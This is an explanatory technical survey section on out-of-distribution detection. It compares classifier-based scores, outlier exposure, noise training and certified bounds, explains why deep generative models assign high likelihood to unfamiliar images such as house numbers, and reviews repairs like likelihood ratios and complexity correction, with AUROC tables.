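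Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited data from the training distribution, the parameters would be known exactly and disagreement would disappear. Airplanes would still be unfamiliar to a classifier of cats and dogs, but the detector would have no signal left to identify them, so epistemic uncertainty cannot be a measure of unfamiliarity.

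They illustrated this by training a Bayesian final layer to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, using features from an existing ImageNet network. As they added training examples, the range of plausible weights narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of an ordinary final layer with a single set of weights.

This objection is strongest for a model like the one in their experiment, where enough data can determine the weights of a single layer. In a deep network, many different weight settings may fit the training distribution equally well but disagree on other inputs, and more data from that distribution won't necessarily remove the disagreement. Even so, the disagreement may be small on a particular unfamiliar input, as it was when the ensemble agreed on the letter "I".

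Uncertainty-based scores can still be useful because label uncertainty and unfamiliarity often occur together, which is why the softmax baseline reached an AUROC of 95% on scenes. Li and colleagues argue that developers cannot count on this correlation, and that it is likely to fail for unfamiliar inputs that share features with the known classes.

### The scores in use in 2026

Researchers still propose new scores of this kind and still use softmax confidence as the standard of comparison. One popular alternative, the energy score, combines all the logits:

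E(x) = log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)).

Unlike softmax, the log-sum-exp of the logits depends on their size as well as the differences between them. It is 2.13 for logits of 2 and 0 but 102.13 for logits of 102 and 100, so a detector can use it to flag an input whose logits are all unusually low.

Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared many scores on the same networks and test sets. The table gives AUROC for some of these scores on CIFAR-10 and the thousand-class version of ImageNet.

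| Score | What it uses | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | The largest probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | All the logits | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| GEN | A form of entropy | 88.2% | 91.4% | 76.9% | 89.8% |
| RMDS | Mahalanobis distance to a class, relative to distance from the data as a whole | 86.2% | 91.3% | 76.5% | 87.0% |
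| ReAct | Logits after capping very large features | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| SCALE | Logits after rescaling the features | 82.6% | 86.4% | 81.4% | 96.5% |
| CADRef | Features relative to class averages | 89.0% | 91.5% | 79.6% | 96.3% |

On ImageNet, the best newer scores beat the baseline by about 11 percentage points on far-OOD images and by up to 5 points on near-OOD ones. But SCALE, the best score in both ImageNet columns, was worse than the baseline in both CIFAR-10 columns. GEN beat the baseline in all eight of Wang and Xiao's comparisons, which also covered two other training sets, but only by about one point or less on near-OOD images. CADRef had the best average rank and beat the baseline in seven of the eight.

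A score's advantage can also depend on the design of the network. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, averaged ImageNet results over three designs, two of them transformers. They tuned any settings on images of random noise rather than realistic unfamiliar images. The baseline's AUROC was 81.7%, compared with 76.7% for SCALE and 79.1% for a score based on the nearest training examples. SCALE did well on the older, non-transformer design, but it relies on familiar images producing larger average feature values than unfamiliar ones, which does not necessarily hold for transformers.

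Some scores did beat the baseline in that test. GEN reached 85.4%, RMDS++, a descendant of the Mahalanobis detector, reached 86.8%, and Pasarkar and Dieng's own score reached 88.5%. RMDS++ has no settings to tune, which removes one of the main weaknesses of the 2018 method, but it took about 65 milliseconds per image with one network, compared with 0.6 for GEN.

The largest reported gains come from tests on easier images. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, tested a 50-layer ImageNet network on four commonly used unfamiliar datasets. FPR@95 was 64.8% for the baseline, 56.5% for ODIN and 21.9% for SCALE, and a combination that included their own method reduced it to 17.0%. When they tried to separate CIFAR-10 from the similar photographs in CIFAR-100, their method was only marginally better than SCALE. They suggest the network's features for the two datasets are too similar.

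## Can a classifier be trained to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs?

A detector added to a trained classifier relies on whatever differences between familiar and unfamiliar inputs happen to appear in the classifier's scores and features. Developers can instead train the network to respond differently to inputs that belong to none of its classes.

### An extra class for everything else

The obvious remedy is to add a "none of these" class, so that a cat-dog classifier has a third answer for an airplane. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) gives three reasons against it. Developers would have to decide whether the class covers every possible grid of pixels or only natural photographs. They would also need to represent all that variety with a finite set of examples. The most serious obstacle, according to Shafaei and colleagues,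 is that the network would have to become much more complex to capture that variety.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. The training set has 50,000 images. Shafaei and colleagues accept that an extra class for unfamiliar inputs might work reasonably well when inputs are small and simple, but they expect covering the possibilities to get harder as inputs grow. If the examples used to train that class leave out some kind of unfamiliar input, the classifier may still confidently assign such inputs to a familiar class.

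Li and colleagues tried the idea on a small scale in 2025. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, and then gave it images from the rest of CIFAR-100. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the classes the network was meant to recognize. The test was harsh because two kinds of object are a very poor sample of everything else.

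### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, kept the original classes and added a large, varied set of extra inputs, the outliers. Their method trains the network to give every known class the same probability when the input is an outlier. For a classifier with K classes, the loss is

average of −log p_y(x) over familiar inputs + λ × average of −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′) over outliers,

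where y is the correct label of x, x′ is an outlier, and λ sets how much the outliers count. With ten classes, the outlier term is lowest, at 2.30, when each class gets 10%. If the network gives one class 99% and splits the rest evenly, the term rises to 6.12. Training therefore penalizes confidence on outliers just as it penalizes mistakes on familiar inputs.

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly applied this to already trained classifiers, continuing the training for a few more passes through the data. For classifiers of small images, they took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web. For larger photographs they used a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, and for text they used sentences from Wikipedia. They removed images that also appeared in the test data and did not adjust λ for each unfamiliar dataset, so the results do not have the tuning problem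 that affected ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector.

The table gives the AUROC of the softmax baseline before and after outlier exposure, averaged over eight to ten unfamiliar datasets for each classifier.

| Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 kinds of object | 64.9% | 92.2% |
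| Places365, 365 kinds of scene | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| Messages from 20 discussion groups | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Film reviews | 61.6% | 89.3% |

Outlier exposure also reduced false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 95% of unfamiliar images, the share of familiar images that the CIFAR-10 detector wrongly flagged fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. (FPR@95 instead fixes the share of familiar images accepted.) The classifier's error rate on familiar images barely changed, rising from 5.16% to 5.27%.

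Outlier exposure also brought the classifier's confidence closer to its accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on an equal mix of familiar and unfamiliar images, counting every answer on an unfamiliar image as wrong. For CIFAR-10, adding outlier exposure to temperature scaling reduced calibration error from 19.4% to 9.3%, using a version of the measure that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

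### Which outliers work?

The benefit can extend well beyond the kinds of outlier used in training. A house-number classifier trained with web photographs as outliers became better at flagging emojis and photographed letters as unfamiliar, even though these look little like the web photographs.

Outlier exposure produced large gains on average, but it barely helped with some unfamiliar inputs that resembled the training data (near-OOD inputs). When a Places365 classifier was trained with ImageNet images as outliers, its AUROC on photographs from other ImageNet classes rose from 63.0% to 86.5%, but on 69 kinds of scene missing from the training data it rose only from 61.5% to 63.1%. A CIFAR-100 classifier's AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images was 75.4% before outlier exposure and 75.7% after.

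The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from 10, 30 or 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes account of how rare unfamiliar inputs are. The score rose from 78.5% with 10 classes to 85.1% with 30, but only to 85.3% with 50. With the web collection, 50,000 images worked nearly as well as a much larger number.

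Making outliers by adding noise to familiar images failed, because the classifier memorized the noise pattern and did no better on other unfamiliar images. Wikipedia sentences worked much better as outliers after processing made them look more like the training text. Without this step, a network could tell the outliers apart by some superficial cue and learn little else. Outliers can also be too hard, since giving more weight to the hardest ones improved detection of the hardest test images but slightly worsened detection of noise.

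In these tests, adding a "none" class was less effective than training the classifier to spread its probability over the known classes, even when both methods used the same broad set of outliers.

Suitable outliers can be hard to collect, so some researchers generate them with a second network trained on the familiar images. In one of Hendrycks and colleagues' comparisons on CIFAR-10, generated outliers raised AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, and further training on real ones raised it to 97.2%. *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) identifies one reason generated outliers can do harm. A generator trained on photographs of horses may produce another recognizable horse, and training on it as an outlier teaches the classifier to be unsure about horses. In the paper's tests, detection got worse as the share of such images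 grew.

Their remedy splits the generated images into two groups by drawing the generator's random inputs from separate ranges. The classifier learns to accept one group and doubt the other, while further training makes its features for the accepted group match those for real familiar images. This lowered the average error on their detection measure by 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on ImageNet, compared with an earlier method that also used generated outliers. It reduces the harm from bad outliers, but the generator still learns only from familiar images.

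### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed a similar scheme at about the same time, using random noise instead of a collection of real images. They wanted to avoid assuming which real images would be unfamiliar. Half of their noise images were training images with the pixels shuffled, and the other half had random pixel values. They then blurred all the noise images and restored the contrast, which gave the noise some of the smoothness of photographs.

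The plain version, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds this term to the usual loss:

λ × average over noise images z of maxₖ log pₖ(z).

The term falls as the highest class probability falls, so it is lowest when all classes are equally likely. In the experiments, half of every training batch was noise.

A network can be unsure about a noise image and still be confident about a slightly different one. The worst-case version, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), therefore looks for the most confident answer near each noise image:

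λ × average over z of max_u maxₖ log pₖ(u), with no pixel of u more than 0.3 from the same pixel of z.

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so this allows fairly large changes. In each training step, a search of 40 small changes finds an approximately worst-case image, and the network learns to be unsure about it.

The table gives the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Plain noise training | Worst-case noise training |
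|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, familiar | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

Both versions left accuracy on familiar images almost unchanged. They worked very well on house numbers, where worst-case training raised AUROC from 85.0% to 98.1%. But neither made the network any less confident about CIFAR-100 images or classrooms. Hein and colleagues observed that confidence was harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images had a structure similar to the training images. Training on noise can make a network less confident about images that lack the structure of photographs, but it is less likely to help with photographs of new animals, which have that structure.

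The same training affected a house-number classifier very differently. With worst-case training, its average confidence on classroom photographs fell from 72% to 15%. Whether noise is a good substitute for unfamiliar inputs therefore also depends on the training data.

Plain training made the network unsure about ordinary noise, but the network still gave confident answers on nearby inputs. Worst-case training removed almost all of these confident answers, as the last row of the table shows. For CIFAR-100 images, the worst-case search made no difference.

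### What can be proved about low confidence?

Noise training cannot rule out high confidence everywhere, because the ReLU theorem still applies to the trained network. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, therefore changed how the system turns the network's output into a final confidence. Their method, certified certain uncertainty (CCU), adds two density models, one for familiar inputs and one for outliers. With equal weight on the two groups, the final probability of class k is

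(pₖ(x) · a(x) + (1/K) · b(x)) / (a(x) + b(x)),

where pₖ(x) is the ordinary softmax probability, a(x) is the density of familiar inputs at x, and b(x) is the density of outliers. If a(x) is much larger than b(x), the network's own probability remains almost unchanged. If b(x) is much larger, every class gets close to 1/K. The order of the classes stays the same, so the correction affects only the confidence.

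Each density model is a sum of 100 bell curves. The proof requires every bell curve for outliers to be wider than every one for familiar inputs, so that the outlier density fades more slowly with distance. Suppose inputs are single numbers and each group has one curve centred at zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for familiar inputs and 2 for outliers. With ten classes, even if the softmax probability stays at 100%, the final confidence falls from 70% at zero to 38% at a distance of 2 and 10.4% at a distance of 4.

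Meinke and Hein prove that this happens in general. For any ε > 0, they give a distance from the training data beyond which the classifier assigns no class a probability above (1 + ε)/K. They also derive an upper limit on its confidence for every input within a given distance of a chosen point. Testing a finite number of images could not establish such a limit.

To test other methods in regions where CCU's guarantee holds, Meinke and Hein took 200 images of random noise and calculated how far the guarantee extended around each. Within these regions, CCU's confidence on a ten-class task could not exceed 11%. They then searched the same regions for images that other CIFAR-10 detectors would score as more familiar than a typical real photograph. The search succeeded every time against softmax confidence, ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector, ensembles and outlier exposure. They also tested a version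 of worst-case training that started from images in the 80 Million Tiny Images collection instead of noise. The search never succeeded against this version on CIFAR-10, and it succeeded in 3.5% of cases on CIFAR-100. The comparison favours CCU because it was made in regions chosen for CCU's guarantee, but it shows that a detector can recognize noise and still fail on images very close to that noise.

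The proof covers inputs far from the training data, measured by a distance between pixel values. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal may be no farther away than a new photograph of a familiar one, and the density models cannot use content to tell the two apart. On such images CCU relies on its outliers, which came from the same web collection that outlier exposure used. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on CIFAR-100, AUROC was 87.3% with ordinary training, 95.3% with outlier exposure and 94.2% with CCU. Worst-case training with the same web images reached only 86.9%, so a good outlier set does not help every method.

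Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, later proved limits on a classifier's confidence around particular unfamiliar images. They calculated the range of values each unit in the network could take if every pixel of an outlier changed by a small amount. If one input to a unit lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, for example, then twice the first minus the second must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this through all the layers gives an upper limit on the confidence, and training then lowers that limit. They obtained useful limits on datasets that they had not used as outliers, with little loss of accuracy.

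A follow-up, *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), combined this kind of guarantee with low confidence on inputs far from the training data, and reported almost no loss in accuracy or in ordinary detection of unfamiliar inputs. These guarantees cover images close to the training data, but each applies only to small changes to one image, so developers cannot compute it in advance for an unfamiliar image they do not have.

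Small changes to an image can defeat detectors that pass ordinary tests. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, found that changes too small to affect what an image showed could make several common detection methods, including outlier exposure, accept an unfamiliar image or reject a familiar one. The attacks used full knowledge of the network, so they are evidence about deliberate misuse more than about accidents. Training on altered versions of both familiar images and outliers made detection much more robust.

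### The cost of doubting too much

A network trained to doubt a wide range of inputs may get worse at some it ought to handle. Li and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one in the ordinary way and one with outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most unfamiliar datasets, but not of handwritten digits, which the researchers attribute to how much digits differ from natural photographs. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points under covariate shift, which they tested with the same kinds of object in photographs from other collections, or in images distorted by effects such as blur, noise and fog.

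Lower confidence alone could not have caused this loss, because accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability. The outliers must have changed what the network learned about the classes. Accuracy also fell on familiar images, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had found almost no change with a different network and different outliers. The loss of accuracy may therefore vary widely, and a test on familiar images alone could miss most of it.

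Li and colleagues conclude that developers should decide whether they want a network to cope with a shift or flag it. Developers can make this decision unintentionally when they choose the outliers used in training. If the outliers for a dog-breed classifier include many wolves, the network may learn to be unsure about wolves, and also about a husky photographed in snow. It may never learn to be unsure about wolves if the outliers are all furniture and buildings. Developers have to choose the outliers before they know what the network will encounter.

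This is less of a problem where unfamiliar inputs are predictable. For a machine that reads handwritten digits on forms, they will mostly be letters, smudges and crossed-out numbers, and its developers can collect examples of all three. Li and colleagues give driving as the opposite case, because developers know that unfamiliar objects will appear on the road but each one may differ from the last.

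## Can a model of the training data recognise what does not belong to it?

A classifier estimates how likely each label is for a given input, but not how likely the input itself is. Developers can train a second model on the training inputs, without their labels, to estimate how likely a new input is, and use it to screen inputs before they reach the classifier.

Researchers usually trace this idea to Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). The developer fits a probability density p(x) to the training inputs and rejects any new input whose density falls below a threshold. Where the density is low, the classifier had few examples to learn from, so there is little reason to trust its answer. For example, a bell curve fitted to the weights of plums and apples would give a 5-kilogram watermelon a density of almost zero.

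A density model of the training data needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs, and it does not depend on the features a classifier learns. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, imagine a classifier that does its task perfectly using only the first pixel of each image. It would be confident about any image with a familiar first pixel, whereas a density model uses every pixel.

### Three ways to model images

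For a long time nobody could fit a good probability density to data as complicated as photographs. By 2018, three kinds of neural network could do it well enough to generate new images.

Autoregressive models, such as PixelCNN, predict the values in an image one at a time, each from the values before it, and multiply the resulting probabilities. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) turn an image into a compact code and back again, and give an approximate density. Normalising flows, such as Glow, use a chain of reversible steps to turn each image x into a point f(x) with the same number of values. Training makes these points follow a simple distribution, usually a standard bell curve in every dimension. The density of an image is then

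log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where p_z is the simple distribution and the last term, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

The likelihood of an input x is the density p(x) that the model assigns to it. Researchers often report it in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) / D, where D is the number of values in the image. A lower number means a higher likelihood. The number is roughly how many bits per value a compression program based on the model would need to store the image.

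### House numbers that seemed likelier than the training data

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether deep generative models give unfamiliar images a low likelihood. They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and another on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

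| Training data | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographed house numbers | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 15.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain grey | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | New pictures of clothing | 2.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten digits | 1.83 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random noise | 8.69 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Plain black | 0.34 |

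The model trained on animals and vehicles gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than new photographs of animals and vehicles. The gap was 1.07 bits per value, or about 3,300 bits per image, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The model therefore gave a typical house-number image a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher. Plain grey images had the highest likelihood of all.

The whole range of likelihoods for house numbers was shifted upwards, so a few extreme images did not cause this. Choi, Jang and Alemi found the same effect independently. When they used likelihood to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, the AUROC was 7.5%, far below the 50% expected by chance. A detector that rejects unlikely inputs would reject most of the photographs before it rejected the house numbers.

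Nalisnick and colleagues found more such pairs. A model trained on photographs of celebrities' faces also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces. A model trained on ImageNet gave house numbers a much higher likelihood than ImageNet images, and gave both CIFAR datasets a modestly higher one. PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same effect. Shafaei and colleagues also reported poor detection with a later version of PixelCNN. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models left the gap almost unchanged. Stopping training early could not have helped either, since house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training.

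The effect disappeared when the training and test datasets were swapped. A model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers, and one trained on digits gave clothing a lower likelihood than digits. A researcher who tested only in this direction might have concluded that the method worked.

### The role of variance

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term. When they split the likelihood into its two parts, house numbers scored slightly lower than photographs on the first part and much higher on the volume term. They then trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, but house numbers still had the higher likelihood.

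For this version they could derive an approximate explanation. If the training data and the unfamiliar data have the same average image, the difference in their average log-likelihoods is approximately

½ Tr(H (Σ_new − Σ_train)),

where H describes how the log-likelihood curves around that average image, and Σ_new and Σ_train describe how much the images in each dataset vary. The log-likelihood curves downwards, like the top of a hill, so images that vary less stay closer to the top and have a higher average likelihood.

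Suppose a model fits its training data perfectly, using a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for each of an image's 3,072 values. If unfamiliar data have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, their average log-likelihood is higher than that of the training data by ½ × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375 per value, or about 1,150 nats over the whole image (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits).

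House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have similar averages, and house numbers vary less in all three colour channels. With the measured variances, the approximate gap in favour of house numbers is

(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²,

where the α's depend on the trained weights and σ² is the variance of the simple distribution. Squares cannot be negative, so no choice of weights could put house numbers behind. This explains why an ensemble does not remove the gap, and why the gap reverses when the model is trained on the less varied dataset. The researchers also tested the explanation directly by moving the pixels of images closer to mid-grey, which reduces their variance. The likelihood rose.

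They call the approximation crude. It is accurate only near the average image, and the simple formula does not apply to the ordinary Glow model, whose volume term varies.

### High density is not the same as typical

A second explanation starts from the fact that, in a distribution with many dimensions, the densest point can be one that almost never occurs. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. That sequence is about 10⁷⁰ times as likely as any particular sequence with 600 heads, but more than 10²⁹⁰ sequences have 600 heads, so the result will almost certainly have about 600 heads.

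The same happens with a standard bell curve in 3,072 dimensions, where the log-density at a point x is

−½‖x‖² − (3,072/2) log 2π.

The density of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is highest at the centre, where ‖x‖ = 0. But the squares of a random sample's coordinates average about 1, so its squared distance from the centre is about 3,072 and its distance about 55.4. Nearly all samples lie in a thin shell between 53 and 58 from the centre. The log-density at the centre is ½ × 3,072 = 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample, so a detector that rejects only low densities would rate the centre as the most ordinary point, even though samples practically never land near it.

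A model's typical set is the region where its samples almost always land. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed that images of house numbers lie outside the typical set of a model trained on CIFAR-10, in a region of higher density. As evidence, they noted that such a model does not generate images resembling house numbers. Their clothing model likewise never generated a plain black image, even though that image had the highest density of any input they tried on it.

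### Penalising disagreement between models

Choi, Jang and Alemi trained five models on the same data and combined their likelihoods in a score named the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

WAIC(x) = average of log p_θ(x) − variance of log p_θ(x),

where θ runs over the five models. A low score marks an input as suspicious. Suppose three models give a familiar image log-likelihoods of −99, −100 and −101, and give an unfamiliar one −80, −90 and −100. The unfamiliar image has the higher average. But its variance is 67, compared with 0.7 for the familiar one, so its score is −157 and the familiar image's is −101.

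| Images compared with CIFAR-10 | AUROC, one model | AUROC, WAIC |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 7.5% | 100% |
| Celebrity faces | 75.6% | 99.7% |
| Shrunken ImageNet photographs | 93.8% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs upside down | 50.6% | 50.4% |

The results on upside-down photographs suggest that the models mostly captured small-scale patterns, which look much the same either way up. ODIN, which uses a classifier, reached 84.2% on the same photographs.

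Choi, Jang and Alemi could not explain why WAIC worked so well on house numbers. In theory, it should not detect points that are too close to the centre of a distribution. When they fitted an ensemble to samples from a bell curve, WAIC was highest at the centre, just as plain likelihood is. Their Glow models' likelihoods varied more from model to model on house numbers than on CIFAR-10 photographs, but nothing guarantees such variation.

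Later tests supported this doubt. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) applied WAIC to autoregressive models trained on images of clothing. When the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, WAIC's AUROC was 22.1%, better than the 8.9% for plain likelihood but far below the 50% expected by chance.

The density approach did better on simpler data. Choi, Jang and Alemi trained models on ordinary credit card transactions and used them to detect fraudulent ones. A single model reached an AUROC of 94.6% and WAIC reached 94.7%, while a classifier trained on labelled examples of fraud reached 99.1%.

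### Dividing out the background

Ren and colleagues attributed the problem to the parts of an input that carry little information about its content. In pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, many pixels are black background, which is easy to predict. Digit images have more of these pixels, so their total likelihood is higher. Among these images, the correlation between the number of black pixels and the log-likelihood was 0.85.

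Their remedy uses a second, background model with the same design. It learns from copies of the training data in which random values, typically 10% to 20% of them, have been replaced. This damages the content but leaves general statistics, such as the amount of black, mostly intact. The score is the log of the likelihood ratio:

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x).

An autoregressive model's log-likelihood is a sum of one term per pixel, so the terms for background pixels largely cancel when the background model's log-likelihood is subtracted from the main model's. Suppose the main model gives a picture of a coat a log-likelihood of −300 for its background and −900 for the coat, while the background model gives −300 and −1,100. The picture's ratio score is 200. If both models give a digit −100 for its background and −500 for its strokes, its score is 0. The coat scores higher even though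 the main model gives it a lower log-likelihood, −1,200 against the digit's −600.

| Training data and unfamiliar inputs | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing, handwritten digits | 8.9% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 9.5% | 93.1% |
| DNA of known bacteria, DNA of newly discovered bacteria | 62.6% | 75.5% |

The bacterial test is the most realistic. The models learned from ten classes discovered before 2011, and the unfamiliar sequences came from classes discovered after 2016. Likelihood depended heavily on how often the letters G and C occur in a sequence, which varies widely among bacteria. The ratio removed most of this effect and reached an AUROC of 75.5%, beating every other method in the comparison, including an ensemble of 20 classifiers at 69.5%. This is still far from reliable, and unfamiliar bacteria were harder to detect the more closely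 they were related to the known ones.

The method also has settings, such as the share of values to replace, which Ren and colleagues chose using unfamiliar data of a different kind from the test data. This is fairer than tuning on the test dataset, but it still requires a guess about what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, showed how much depends on that guess. They trained VAEs on CIFAR-10 and used celebrity faces at different brightness levels as the unfamiliar images. When the background model was trained on images with randomly replaced pixels, the likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 1.0% on very dark faces and 87.0% on very bright ones. When it was trained on blurred images instead, the AUROC was 94.1% on the darkest faces and 0.4% on the brightest. Ren and colleagues had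 designed their method for autoregressive models, so a test with VAEs may understate its performance.

### Correcting for simple images

Plain images compress well, and they also had the highest likelihoods. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured each image's complexity by its file size after ordinary compression, such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood across a dozen datasets was below −0.9. They concluded that a detector using file size alone would perform about the same as one using a trained model's likelihood.

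They also made random noise simpler by averaging neighbouring pixels into larger and larger blocks, and the likelihood rose at each step. They took this as evidence that complexity drives likelihood. But averaging noise also moves pixel values closer to mid-grey, so the variance explanation predicts the same rise.

Their score subtracts the compressed size L(x), in bits per dimension, from the model's own figure:

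S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/D − L(x).

A higher score is more suspicious. Suppose a model needs 3.5 bits per value for a CIFAR-10 photograph and the compression program needs 5, while for a house number they need 2.4 and 3. Subtracting gives scores of −1.5 and −0.6, so the house number now looks more suspicious. This score is also a likelihood ratio, with a general-purpose compression program in place of a trained background model. It needs no extra training, and the only setting to choose is the compression program.

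| Images compared with CIFAR-10 | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain colour | 2.4% | 100% | 0.6% | 100% |
| House numbers | 8.3% | 95.0% | 8.3% | 92.9% |
| Celebrity faces | 62.1% | 86.3% | 62.4% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 71.6% | 64.2% | 58.9% |

The correction works very well on simple images. But on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, whose photographs are about as complex as CIFAR-10's, PixelCNN++ stayed near chance or got worse. Glow scored higher, but Serrà and colleagues compared the unfamiliar images with the photographs the model had trained on. New CIFAR-10 photographs, which ideally would be indistinguishable from the training photographs and give an AUROC of 50%, gave 61.8% in the same comparison. Part of Glow's result on CIFAR-100 may therefore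 reflect the difference between images it had trained on and images it had not.

### Testing for typicality

If unfamiliar images can have likelihoods that are too high, a detector could flag those as well. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues takes a batch of M inputs and flags the whole batch if

| (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H | > ε,

where H is the average of −log p over the training data. To set the threshold ε, they draw many random batches of familiar inputs and choose a value that few of them exceed. For the CIFAR-10 model, the training photographs average 3.39 bits per dimension. A large batch of house numbers, at about 2.39, is a whole bit away and easy to flag.

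Single images are harder to judge, because familiar images differ so much from one another. A photograph of an airplane against a clear sky may need no more bits than a house number. Serrà and colleagues object that the test only works on batches of inputs of the same type, whereas a system in a car or a hospital must usually judge one input at a time. The test can also miss a mixed batch. If half of the images need 2.4 bits and the other half 4.4, the average is 3.4, and the test accepts them all.

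Nalisnick and colleagues reported that their test succeeded in several cases where plain likelihood had failed, but that results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between kinds of model. They acknowledged that the test cannot detect data whose typical set lies inside the model's.

Choi, Jang and Alemi tried a typicality score for single images, which measured how far an image's point in the latent space of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 was from the shell of radius 55.4 where samples should lie. Its AUROC was 74.4% on house numbers but only 22.9% on faces and 12.3% on shrunken ImageNet photographs. The CIFAR-10 photographs themselves lay closer to the centre than the shell, so the model had not learned the distribution that the score assumed.

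Li and colleagues raise the more basic objection that what counts as typical depends on what one measures. The data do not determine which measurement a detector should use, and two measurements can give opposite results. For the standard bell curve in 3,072 dimensions, the centre is extremely unusual in its distance from the origin, but its average coordinate is 0, as expected of a sample. The point whose coordinates are all 1 is at a typical distance from the centre, 55.4, but its average coordinate of 1 is about 55 standard deviations from the expected value.

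### The repairs compared

Choi, Yoon and colleagues tested several repairs and their own score, ROSE, on the same models. ROSE estimates how much the model's weights would change if the new input were added to the training data. The table gives AUROC for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10.

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction (PNG) | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 8.1% | 5.0% | 91.0% | 90.7% |
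| Celebrity faces | 42.8% | 33.3% | 58.8% | 77.8% |
| Scenes | 59.5% | 59.3% | 66.0% | 52.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0% | 82.5% | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| Random noise | 100% | 100% | 17.2% | 100% |
| One plain colour | 27.7% | 22.3% | 100% | 97.3% |

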